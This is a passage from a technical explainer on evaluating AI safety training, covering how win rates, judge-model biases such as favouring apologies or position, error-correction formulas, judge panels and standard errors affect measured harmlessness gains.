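| Wins, ties and losses against the baseline | 50, 50, 0 | 50, 50, 0 | 50, 0, 50 |
| Win rate, each tie as half a win | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Harmful responses | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in the harmful-response rate | 0 points | 50 points | 50 points |

Models A and B have the same win rate, although only B reduced the number of harmful responses. Their win rates remain equal under other tie rules, at 100% if ties are left out and 50% if ties count as non-wins. Model C eliminated every harmful response, but its win rate looks like no improvement.

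If the judge always prefers a harmless response to a harmful one, wins and losses do limit how much the harmful-response rate can have changed. Each prompt where the new model replaces a harmful response with a harmless one is a win, and each prompt where it does the reverse is a loss. The number of harmful responses can therefore fall by at most the number of wins and rise by at most the number of losses. With 50 wins and no losses, it can fall by anywhere from 0 to 50, and Models A and B are at the two ends of that range.

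Wins like Model A's do occur. Zhou and colleagues print responses to a question about suicide from versions of their model with different weights on harmlessness. They comment that one response is still harmful but "not terrible", whereas the version trained only for helpfulness gives a very harmful one. A judge that considers severity should prefer the milder response, but both count as harmful in a harmful-response rate.

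### What the baseline changes

**The model before preference training** is the most common baseline, and often a weak one. If the judge looks only at whether each response is harmful, and each tie counts as half a win, the win rate follows directly from the harmful-response rates:

win rate = 50% + ½ × (baseline's harmful-response rate − new model's harmful-response rate)

A program that always refuses would get a win rate of about 77% over Alpaca-7B. The same program would get 55% against a baseline that is harmful on 10% of prompts, and 51% against one that is harmful on 2%. A higher win rate may therefore just reflect a more harmful starting model.

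**The dataset's preferred response** is a fixed text, so every method faces the same opponent. It is only as good as the dataset, however, and many preferred responses in Anthropic HH are themselves harmful. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, use this baseline for PKU-SafeRLHF. They study SAIL, a method that trains a model on preferences between responses it generates during training, and propose SAIL-RevKL, which adds a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. GPT-4 compared responses from a small Qwen model with the dataset's preferred ones:

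| Method | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate, each tie as half a win | Mean score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26% | 14% | 60% | 33% | −2.21 |
| SAIL | 29% | 0% | 71% | 29% | −2.00 |
| SAIL-RevKL | 43% | 6% | 51% | 46% | −0.89 |

SAIL-RevKL scores best on every measure, though it still loses to the preferred response more often than it wins. Of the other two methods, SAIL has more outright wins, but DPO is ahead if each tie counts as half a win. Wu and colleagues say the comparison tests the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, so these figures don't measure harmlessness alone.

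The win rate and the mean score can also rank models differently. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, the SAIL-RevKL version of the Phi-3 model won 30% of comparisons and lost 30%, while the SAIL version won 15% and lost 25%. Counting each tie as half a win, SAIL-RevKL has the better win rate, 50% to 45%, but SAIL has the better mean score difference, −0.15 against −0.30. SAIL-RevKL must therefore have lost by larger margins, on average, than it won by.

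**A rival method** is the most direct baseline for a paper that claims to improve on existing methods. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* proposes RACO, which adjusts each training step when the helpfulness and harmlessness labels pull the model in different directions. GPT-5.1 compared its responses with those of two rivals: AMoPO and a version of DPO that adds up the losses for the two objectives. With equal weight on helpfulness and harmlessness, RACO's win rates over the two rivals were:

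| Starting model | Win rates over the two rivals |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 50.6% and 59.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.5% and 49.4% |
| Gemma3-4B-Instruct | 48.8% and 47.0% |
| Gemma3-4B-Base | 59.0% and 71.1% |

(All eight figures are very close to multiples of 1/166. This would fit 83 prompts with each tie as half a win, or 83 prompts judged in both orders. One prompt would then be worth 1.2 points.)

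The judge, GPT-5.1, was told to consider both criteria but to put harmlessness first. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* uses this instruction to explain some of RACO's weaker results at high harmlessness weights, where competing methods gained a little harmlessness by giving up a lot of helpfulness. The explanation is reasonable, but it means the win rate depends on how the judge weighs one criterion against the other, a dependence that the decoupled labels in BeaverTails were meant to avoid.

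A win rate over a rival also doesn't show whether either method improved on the starting model. If both made it more harmful, the one that did less damage would win. The RACO paper lets readers compare against the starting models by plotting their harmlessness and helpfulness scores separately as well.

### The PKU-SafeRLHF win rates

Ji and colleagues use two of these baselines in *PKU-SafeRLHF*. They used Safe RLHF to train two versions of each of three Alpaca models, one on BeaverTails and one on PKU-SafeRLHF. They then compared each version with the untrained model, and the two versions with each other. The "expected" column below shows the Bradley-Terry prediction for the direct comparison, calculated from the two win rates against the untrained model.

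| Harmlessness win rate | Alpaca1 | Alpaca2 | Alpaca3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on BeaverTails, over untrained | 83.7% | 63.8% | 77.1% |
| Trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, over untrained | 86.5% | 94.0% | 92.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF over BeaverTails, expected | 56% | 90% | 79% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF over BeaverTails, reported | 88.41% | 86.50% | 92.33% |

The version of Alpaca1 trained on PKU-SafeRLHF beat the untrained model with odds of 6.4 to 1, and the other trained version beat it with odds of 5.1 to 1. If one score per model were enough to predict these win rates, the PKU-SafeRLHF version should beat the other trained version 56% of the time (odds of 6.4 to 5.1), but it reportedly won 88% of the time.

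The example with Models A and B suggests one explanation. Both have a 75% win rate over the baseline, so the formula predicts a 50% win rate for B over A. But B would beat A on all 50 prompts where A is harmful and tie on the rest, for a win rate of 75%. A weak baseline loses to both slightly better and much better responses, so two models can have the same win rate against it and still differ greatly. The two sets of comparisons may also have used different prompts or judges. The paper doesn't report the judge, the number of prompts or the tie rule for either set.

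In the direct comparison, the judge usually picked the version trained on PKU-SafeRLHF as less harmful for all three models. It also picked that version as more helpful, with win rates of 81% to 90%. Because the results agree across three models, a fluke in one training run is unlikely to explain them.

The win rates don't show how often any of these models responds harmfully. If each tie counted as half a win, and the judge considered only whether responses were harmful, Alpaca2's 94.0% win rate would require the untrained model to respond harmfully to at least 88% of the prompts. If it responded harmfully to fewer, some of the wins must have come from differences of degree between two harmful or two harmless responses.

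Ji and colleagues also take the results as evidence that their data is high quality. Other differences between the datasets could have contributed. The responses in PKU-SafeRLHF come from all three Alpaca models, whereas those in BeaverTails come only from the original Alpaca-7B. Alpaca2 and Alpaca3 could therefore learn from labels on their own responses in PKU-SafeRLHF but not in BeaverTails. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap is about as large for Alpaca1, whose responses are in both datasets.

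The choice of judge could also affect the win rate. GPT-4 suggested labels to the annotators of PKU-SafeRLHF and inspected samples of their work. If GPT-4 was also the judge, it would tend to favour a model trained on labels it had helped produce.

### From Elo scores to win rates

Some papers report Elo scores instead of win rates. Dai and colleagues had GPT-4 and human evaluators compare Alpaca-7B and the three Beaver models in pairs, and then fitted a score to each model that best reproduced the results. Only differences between Elo scores have a meaning. On the standard scale, a lead of d points corresponds to

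win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Assuming that they used this scale, the gains of Beaver-v3 over Alpaca-7B convert as follows:

| Criterion | Evaluator | Elo gain | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-4 | +268 | 82% |
| Harmlessness | Humans | +238 | 80% |
| Helpfulness | GPT-4 | +245 | 80% |
| Helpfulness | Humans | +364 | 89% |

Dai and colleagues call the two sets of evaluations "almost consistent". That is fair for harmlessness, where the win rates differ by less than three points, but generous for helpfulness. Beaver-v3 would lose about 20% of helpfulness comparisons with Alpaca-7B by GPT-4's scores, but only 11% by the human scores. The evaluators also disagree about what the training mainly achieved. GPT-4 found a slightly larger gain in harmlessness than in helpfulness, while humans found a much larger gain in helpfulness.

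Similar win rates don't imply that GPT-4 and the humans agreed on individual prompts. If there are no ties, and one judge gives a model a win rate of 82% while another gives it 80%, the two could still pick different winners on up to 38% of prompts. This would happen if the 18% of prompts the model lost under the first judge didn't overlap with the 20% it lost under the second.

The harmful-response rate is needed to interpret the 80% win rate from human evaluators. Its fall of 51 percentage points would be enough to produce a win rate of 75% by the earlier formula. Most of the win rate could therefore come from replacing harmful responses with harmless ones, which makes Beaver-v3 look much more like Model B than Model A. This is only a rough check, since the Elo scores are fitted and the handling of ties is unclear.

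Elo scores also assume that one number per model can account for the outcome of every pairing. The Alpaca1 results above may be a case where that assumption fails.

### When both models are already safe

A harmlessness win rate stops distinguishing between models once neither does much harm. In an extreme case, the SHARD experiment by Manoranjan and colleagues (June 2026), the judge declared ties on harmlessness in 99.8% of comparisons between one model's original and rewritten responses, leaving two decisive verdicts per 1,000. If each tie counts as half a win, the win rate must be between 49.9% and 50.1%. If ties are left out, the win rate over 1,000 comparisons depends entirely on those two verdicts and can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

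The same judge usually found the rewritten responses more helpful, so it was perfectly able to tell the responses apart. There was just very little difference in harmlessness for it to find. (A tie can also mean that the judge missed a real difference, and a win rate can't distinguish the two cases.)

Telling the judge to avoid ties would hide the problem. Suppose two models are harmless on all 1,000 prompts, and a judge that must choose prefers the more cautious response. If the new model is more cautious on 700 prompts, its win rate is 70%, although there was no harm to remove. A developer who selects models by this win rate would be selecting for caution, and probably for over-refusal.

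Saturation also makes win rates from different years hard to compare. A method that won 80% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B in 2023 may win 52% against a recent chat model, even if it removes most of the remaining harm. A large win rate over a model that was already safe needs an explanation, because removing harmful responses can't produce it unless most ties are left out.

### What a win rate is good for

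Win rates are most useful when two models both give harmful responses and the severity of the harm matters. In the barking dog example, one model might give an exact dose of a dangerous pill, and another might mention a mild sedative without a dose. A harmful-response rate counts both as equally harmful, but a judge comparing the two can register the improvement. Model A's milder responses could be valuable for the same reason.

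Win rates also suit a choice between two versions of the same model, such as two training runs with different settings. Both versions respond to the same prompts, so neither gets a more provocative set. The developer only needs to know which version is better, and comparing the two directly is more informative than comparing each with a weak baseline.

BeaverTails provides some evidence that comparisons are not more reliable than absolute labels, even though a judge comparing two responses doesn't have to decide where harm begins. Its agreement rates were much lower for harmlessness comparisons than for safety labels.

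A win rate is much easier to interpret alongside the harmful-response rates of both models on the same prompts. If Model A had a 75% win rate and its harmful-response rate was 50% both before and after, a reader would know that its responses had become milder but were harmful just as often. For Model B, with the same win rate, the report would show a fall from 50% to 0%.

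## How do judge errors distort the result, and can they be corrected?

A judge model's random mistakes mostly cancel out over a few thousand verdicts, but consistent mistakes, such as passing any response that sounds polite, can produce a gain when no response has become safer. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) measured both kinds. When they ran the same safety comparisons twice, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts, but the win rates moved by only half a point. Adding an apology to one model's responses moved the win rates by 15 points.

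### An apology in front of a harmful response

For this experiment, safety annotators wrote 576 prompts about misinformation, toxicity, self-harm, sexual content and child sexual abuse material. Five models responded to them, which gave 2,303 pairs of responses, half of them on the last topic. Eleven judge models from five developers then said which response in a pair was safer, or declared a tie. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant altered five surface features that have no bearing on safety:

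- *Apology:* an apology precedes the otherwise unchanged response.
- *Authority:* the response cites an invented source.
- *Halo:* the response ends with an offer of further help.
- *Verbosity:* the response says the same thing in more words.
- *Position:* the two responses swap places.

The tie test compares a response with an altered copy of itself, so the right verdict is always a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons the altered copy wins minus the percentage it loses, so it runs from −100 to 100. An unbiased judge scores zero.

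Their win-rate test is closer to ordinary use. It starts from the win rate between two models, adds the feature to every response from one of them, and measures how far the win rate moves. The researchers did this for each model in turn and averaged the two changes. When testing any feature other than position, they also showed every pair in both orders. These are the results for apologies and position:

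| Judge | Apology, tie test | Apology, win-rate test | Position, tie test | Position, win-rate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 | 64 | 4 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | −36 | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | 0 | −12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | −1 | −16 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −11 | −29 |
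| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | 5 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | 0 | −15 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 76 | 12 | 1 | −23 |

(For position, a positive number means that the judge favours whichever response comes first.)

GPT-4 Turbo almost always preferred the apologetic copy, although the rest of the text was identical. Apologies had less effect in the win-rate test, presumably because two real responses differ in other ways that can influence the judge. Position had more effect in that test, up to 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku. Showing each pair in both orders cancels out position bias but not apology bias, because the apology is part of the response.

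The other three features mattered less. Invented sources lowered win rates by up to 8 points with some judges and raised them with none. Extra words and offers of help changed win rates by at most 2 points.

Apology bias can inflate harmlessness gains because safety training teaches models to apologize, as Chehbouni and colleagues found with Anthropic HH. The baseline is often a model without this training, so a judge that rewards apologies gives the trained model an advantage whatever the rest of its response contains. Beaver-v1's partial refusal to answer the question about murder weapons could benefit from this bias.

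The 15-point shift is an extreme case, however, because it comes from adding an apology to every response of one model while leaving the harmful content in place. If a trained model apologized but still gave harmful content in a fifth of its responses, the shift would be closer to 3 points. Most apologies from a safety-trained model probably come with a real refusal, in which case the judge is usually right to call the response safer.

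Checking a judge against human verdicts doesn't reliably expose this bias. The 11 judges agreed with the human annotators on 62% to 71% of the pairs. Command R Plus, whose verdicts apologies hardly affected, was at the bottom of that range, while GPT-4 Turbo was at 67%. If most of the safe responses in a validation set open with an apology, a judge that simply picks the response with an apology will agree closely with the human annotators.

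### Are newer judges better?

The judges in that experiment are from 2023 and 2024, and researchers had already noticed that judges of that period weighted style heavily. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked four judges for an overall preference and for separate preferences on five criteria. Models' overall scores correlated at 0.999 with their style scores and at 0.73 with their safety scores. In another test, changing one important fact in each response lowered a model's score by 13%, while a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The study used general chat prompts on which most models had nearly the same safety score, so safety could have little effect on the overall result. The study is therefore better evidence that judges undervalue accuracy than that they ignore harm.

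*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports negligible position bias for all five judges it tested. Progress between model generations can't fully explain this, because one of the five was GPT-4o, and position had moved its win rates by 15 points in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's safety comparisons. The kind of comparison probably matters too. Four of the five judges still strongly preferred responses with markdown formatting (headings, bold type and lists) to plain text with the same content. On a sample of 30 such pairs, these four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. A preference method that teaches a model to write more lists could therefore gain from a judge's formatting bias.

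When judges label single responses, the effect of style varies by judge. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, restyled 600 responses without changing their content and had eight automatic judges label both versions. Most of the judges barely changed their verdicts. In the worst case, one widely used chat model reversed about a fifth of its correct "unsafe" verdicts, and a purpose-built safety classifier reversed about an eighth. Another safety classifier changed its verdicts no more often than when it saw the same text twice.

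Stricter grading instructions to ignore tone and consider only usable harmful content cut the chat model's worst error roughly tenfold. The error rate therefore depends on the instructions as well as the model, so a reader can't tell how reliable a safety rate is from the judge's name alone.

How much judges disagree also depends on the subject of the prompt. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six judges assess GPT-4o Mini's responses to about 350 prompts. The judges gave fairly similar safety verdicts on prompts about violence and other overt harms. On prompts about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 called most responses unsafe, on the ground that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges called far more of them safe.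 Without human labels, the experiment can't show which judge was right, but a researcher who switched judges would get a very different harmful-response rate from the same responses.

They also translated the responses into five languages to test whether each judge's verdicts stayed the same. On the advice prompts, the judge Command-A gave the same safety verdict 98.7% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.09. The two figures can differ this much when nearly every response gets the same verdict. A judge that always answered "safe" would have 100% raw agreement, so high raw agreement doesn't show that a judge can tell safe responses from unsafe ones.

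### Correcting a harmless rate

A judge that labels single responses can make two kinds of mistake, and one agreement figure can't separate them. Sensitivity is the share of harmless responses that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of harmful responses that it flags. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, measured the corresponding error rates for four public safety classifiers on 100 responses, half of them harmful according to human annotators. They then had a language model rewrite the responses as stories and ran the classifiers again:

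| Judge | Sensitivity, original | Specificity, original | Sensitivity, as stories | Specificity, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 78% | 88% | 86% | 64% |
| ShieldGemma | 90% | 50% | 96% | 30% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 88% | 96% | 82% | 98% |
| WildGuard | 88% | 98% | 94% | 88% |

Each figure rests on 50 responses, so one response is worth 2 percentage points. Human labels for the stories matched the original labels, so the changes are classifier errors. If a model gives harmless responses to 70% of prompts, the HarmBench classifier would pass 58% of its responses in the original style and 71% of them as stories. Switching to stories would make the model appear to improve by 13 percentage points without making it any safer.

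If we know the two rates, we can undo the error. The responses that a judge passes include the harmless ones it recognizes and the harmful ones it misses:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends using it for judge models and estimating sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which is a sample of responses that people have also labelled.

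Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, and it passes 70% of the old model's responses and 80% of the new model's:

- Old model: (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.75 = 66.7%
- New model: (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.60 / 0.75 = 80%

The new model's measured rate stays at 80% because the judge's errors happen to balance. Out of 100 responses, it wrongly passes 4 of the 20 harmful ones and wrongly flags 4 of the 80 harmless ones. The same error rates would overstate a true rate below 80% and understate one above it. A model that never gave a harmful response would score only 95%.

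The corrected gain is 13.3 percentage points, compared with the 10 points measured using the judge. If a judge has the same error rates on both models, the observed gain equals the true gain multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.75 here. These errors therefore make a real gain look smaller. Judge errors can create or exaggerate a gain only if the error rates differ between the two models.

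The correction also makes the result less precise, because the calibration set is a sample too. With 1,000 test responses, the observed 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5 points either way. If sensitivity and specificity are estimated from 100 harmless and 100 harmful responses, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives about 6 points either way for the corrected figure. Most of the added uncertainty comes from sensitivity, because most of the new model's responses are harmless. Labeling more harmless responses would therefore reduce the uncertainty most. Lee and colleagues use a small labeled pilot set of each type to calculate how to divide the remaining labels.

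These corrections treat human labels as the truth, so the corrected rate estimates what those annotators would have reported if they had labelled every response, including any errors they would have made.

### When the judge treats the two models differently

Suppose that training has taught the new model to wrap some of its harmful answers in apologies and warnings, and that the judge catches only 60% of this model's harmful responses. The observed rates are still 70% and 80%, but the new model's corrected rate is now

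(0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55 = 72.7%

The gain shrinks from 13.3 points to 6, and it would disappear if specificity on the new model's responses were 0.50. A researcher could not tell these cases apart using only the judge's output and would have to collect human labels for the new model's responses.

Lee and colleagues show that the formula can tolerate a calibration set with a different mix of responses, as long as the judge's error rates depend only on whether a response is truly correct (or, here, harmless). Under that condition, a judge could be calibrated once and its error rates reused for every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when the error rates also depend on which model wrote the response.

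Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on exam questions with known answers. On the biology questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of roughly 19 to 49 points, which would have made a reader very confident in the wrong ranking.

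The size of this error comes from the correction's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes correct and incorrect answers equally often. Because the correction divides by J, a mistake in the assumed error rates distorts the result more as J shrinks. Mistral Large had a J of about 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Calibrating the judge separately for each model removed the confident mistake, but the interval for the difference then ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful.

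Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the models before sharing a calibration. This check can expose a problem but can't rule one out. On the mathematics questions, the two models performed almost equally well and the estimated difference in J was compatible with zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

The J of 0.09 is exceptionally poor, and it comes from judging exam answers rather than safety. Calculated from Eiras and colleagues' figures, J is 0.86 for WildGuard and 0.84 for Llama Guard 3 on the original responses, so a correction based on either would amplify errors only slightly. For ShieldGemma, J is 0.40 on the original responses and 0.26 on the stories. As with exam answers, a safety judge's error rates can differ between the models it evaluates, and the experiments on apologies and style give good reason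 to expect such differences after safety training. Win rates have the same problem, because the formula also relates the share of responses a judge prefers to the share people would prefer.

Another approach is to estimate how much a judge favors a surface feature and subtract that effect. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that this helps only if the feature is irrelevant to the true verdict. In one set of summaries, humans rated the longer ones higher, and removing the judge's preference for length made it worse at finding the best summaries. The same could happen with apologies. A response that opens with one is often a real refusal, so removing the judge's whole preference for apologies would also make it worse at recognizing refusals.

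### Do panels of judges help?

If judges made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be much more accurate than a single verdict. Nine independent judges who are each right 70% of the time would reach the right majority about 90% of the time. Real judges tend to make the same mistakes on the same items. A standard formula expresses the loss as an effective number of independent judges:

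effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each item had labels from 100 people, so the majority label was a solid reference. The correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, no number of extra judges could raise the figure above 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. (Kohli could identify the best judge because the right answers were available. A researcher without human labels would have to guess.)

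Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, repeated the exercise on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF:

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models, two prompts each | 63% | 2.95 | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 71% | 1.37 | 68.0% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 67% | 3.11 | 71.3% |

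The three frontier models come from different companies, but together they provided little more information than one judge, and their majority vote was less accurate than the three models' average accuracy. Mixing strong and weak models worked better because their mistakes overlapped less.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem for the frontier models, because "accuracy" here means agreement with the dataset's label. If the label is wrong and all three judges are right, the calculation records a shared error. Three perfect judges would disagree with exactly the same faulty labels, so their errors would have a correlation of 1 and they would count as one judge. Harmlessness labels are noisy enough for this to matter, since the frontier judges' 71% is close to the highest noise ceiling estimated for BeaverTails comparisons. Kohli's result is harder to explain this way because the reference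 labels were much better.

Shared errors also make a result look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly sampled 100 pairs from another dataset and tested whether ten judges preferred one set of responses to the other. In 28% of the samples, a test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference, while a test that counted each pair once did not.

A panel of judges can reduce a bias if its members are biased in opposite directions. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant built a three-member jury from Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, partly because Claude favoured the second position and Llama the first. The jury was less sensitive to surface features than typical single judges and agreed with people about as often as the best single judge, but apologies and position still affected its decisions. They chose the members after seeing how each had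 done in the same two tests, so the jury might do less well on new data.

### How many human labels can a judge save?

Human labels are needed even for a judge that agrees with people nearly all the time. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with 95% agreement can overstate or understate a model's score by up to 5 points. If it overstates one model's score and understates another's, it can hide or reverse a true gap of almost 10 points. Agreement would have to be above 99% for each model to guarantee the right order for two models 2 points apart.

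High agreement can increase the risk of a false discovery. In Arawjo's simulations (*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, 2026), significance tests on raw judge scores produced too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk peaked at levels researchers call "almost perfect". This is probably because a small, constant bias is easier to detect when there is little random noise. The test correctly detects a difference in the judge's scores, but the researcher mistakes it for a difference between the models.

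Prediction-powered inference uses human labels to measure this bias directly. People label a random sample of the model's responses, and the judge labels those and many more:

estimate = judge's rate on the unlabelled responses + (human rate − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

For example, a judge might pass 80% of 10,000 responses. On a further 400 that people have also labelled, it passes 81% and the people pass 74%. The judge's pass rate is 7 points too high on those 400, so subtracting 7 points from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 73%. This correction doesn't need separate figures for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, but the labelled responses have to come from the model being evaluated.

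A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when its verdicts predict human verdicts poorly. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, with a 95% interval of 5.9 to 23.7. The true lead was 4.8 points, which is outside that interval. Fiedler still found PPI++ the most reliable of the methods tested.

Dorner and colleagues worked out how much a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed for such an estimate. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels on one model's responses. Even with unlimited verdicts, the judge can reduce the number needed by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − ρ²). They also prove that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge's agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the model's score. In that case, a researcher who would otherwise need 1,000 human labels still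 needs at least 500.

They list safety benchmarks among the uses of their theorem, with the model's score being its harmless rate. The limit becomes more restrictive as models get safer. Here is what it implies for the judge from the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80:

| Model's true harmless rate | Judge's agreement with people | ρ² | Most that one human label can be worth |
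|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92.0% | 0.56 | 2.3 labels |
| 95% | 94.3% | 0.33 | 1.5 labels |
| 99% | 94.9% | 0.10 | 1.1 labels |

Agreement rises from row to row, but the judge becomes less useful. At a true rate of 99%, most of the responses it flags are harmless, so a flag is weak evidence that a response is harmful. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. By that standard, this judge is worth using for the first model but too poor to use for the last.

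The first row exceeds the doubling limit because the judge's agreement is well above the model's harmless rate. Dorner and colleagues expect larger savings where judging is much easier than the task. That may often be true of harmlessness, since recognizing a dangerous recipe can be easier than refusing every request for one. They also found that judges that report their confidence can save somewhat more than judges that give only a yes or no. In the earlier applications they reviewed, though, the gain rarely exceeded 50%.

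How researchers choose the responses for human labelling matters more than the quality of the judge. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) proposes a method in which people check a random sample of the judges' work and researchers can look at the results at any point without invalidating them. In one simulation, all the judges failed together on about 8% of the items, so combining their verdicts could not correct those errors. The method's confidence intervals remained valid because they depend on the random checks, not on the judges' accuracy. Worse judges only increase the number of human labels needed for the same precision.

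## How large must a gain be to exceed chance?

Of the ten methods that Zhu and colleagues compared on Anthropic HH, PORT had the highest safety rate, 0.55. SamS, which picks the training pairs for each batch, came second with 0.53. Each rate comes from 100 responses, so PORT's lead is two responses.

### Five sources of variation

If researchers repeated an experiment like this from scratch, the result would change for at least five reasons. They would draw other prompts, the model would make other random choices as it writes (decoding), and the judge might give other verdicts on the same text. Training would start from another random seed, and the researchers might pick another checkpoint or other settings. The usual error bars each cover only some of this:

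| Source of variation | Error bar across prompts, one trained model | Spread over repeated runs of one trained model | Spread over training seeds, same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | Yes | No | No |
| Decoding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random judge errors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training seed | No | No | Yes |
| Checkpoint and settings | No | No | No |

None of them covers a judge's systematic errors, which, as Fiedler points out, bias the estimate however precise it looks.

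*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) criticizes the practice of running a model several times on the same questions and reporting the spread of its scores as the only noise. A model that always gave the same responses would have a spread of zero, but its score would still change with a new set of questions.

Decoding settings affect results on single prompts more than they affect averages. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) had four mid-sized models each respond to 876 harmful prompts 20 times per prompt, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls randomness). A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got more than one label. Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the likeliest next word, 5% to 12% of prompts got more than one label,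 partly because the judge was inconsistent.

Most of these changes cancel out in a safety rate. If 100 of 500 prompts were coin flips and the model responded consistently to the rest, the rate would typically move by 1 percentage point between runs. Instability also varies by topic. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found unstable labels on 89% of copyright requests and on none of the 15 self-harm requests.

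### The standard error of a rate and of a gain

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured rate and the rate on the whole population of prompts. For a share p of n prompts with one response each, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

PORT's 55 safe responses out of 100 have a standard error of 5.0 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 45% to 65%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error next to every score. When two models respond to separate samples of prompts, the standard error of the difference is

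SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

For PORT and SamS, the standard error of the difference is 7.0 points, so the 2-point lead is 0.3 standard errors. Wang uses nearly the same numbers, 52 against 50 correct answers out of 100, as an example of a meaningless difference. PORT's 13-point lead over plain DPO is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the conventional significance threshold of 1.96.

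These formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which needs a reasonably large sample. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails at the extremes. If all 100 responses are safe, for example, it gives a standard error of zero. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which in that case runs from 96.3% to 100%. For PORT's 55 out of 100, the choice hardly matters, since the Wilson interval runs from 45.2% to 64.4%.

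### Comparing models on the same prompts

The formula for separate samples is usually too pessimistic when both models respond to the same prompts. Some prompts are hard for both models and others are easy for both, and neither kind helps to tell the models apart. Only the prompts with different verdicts do. If only the new model is safe on b prompts, and only the old one on c prompts, then

gain = (b − c) / n

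SE of the gain = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

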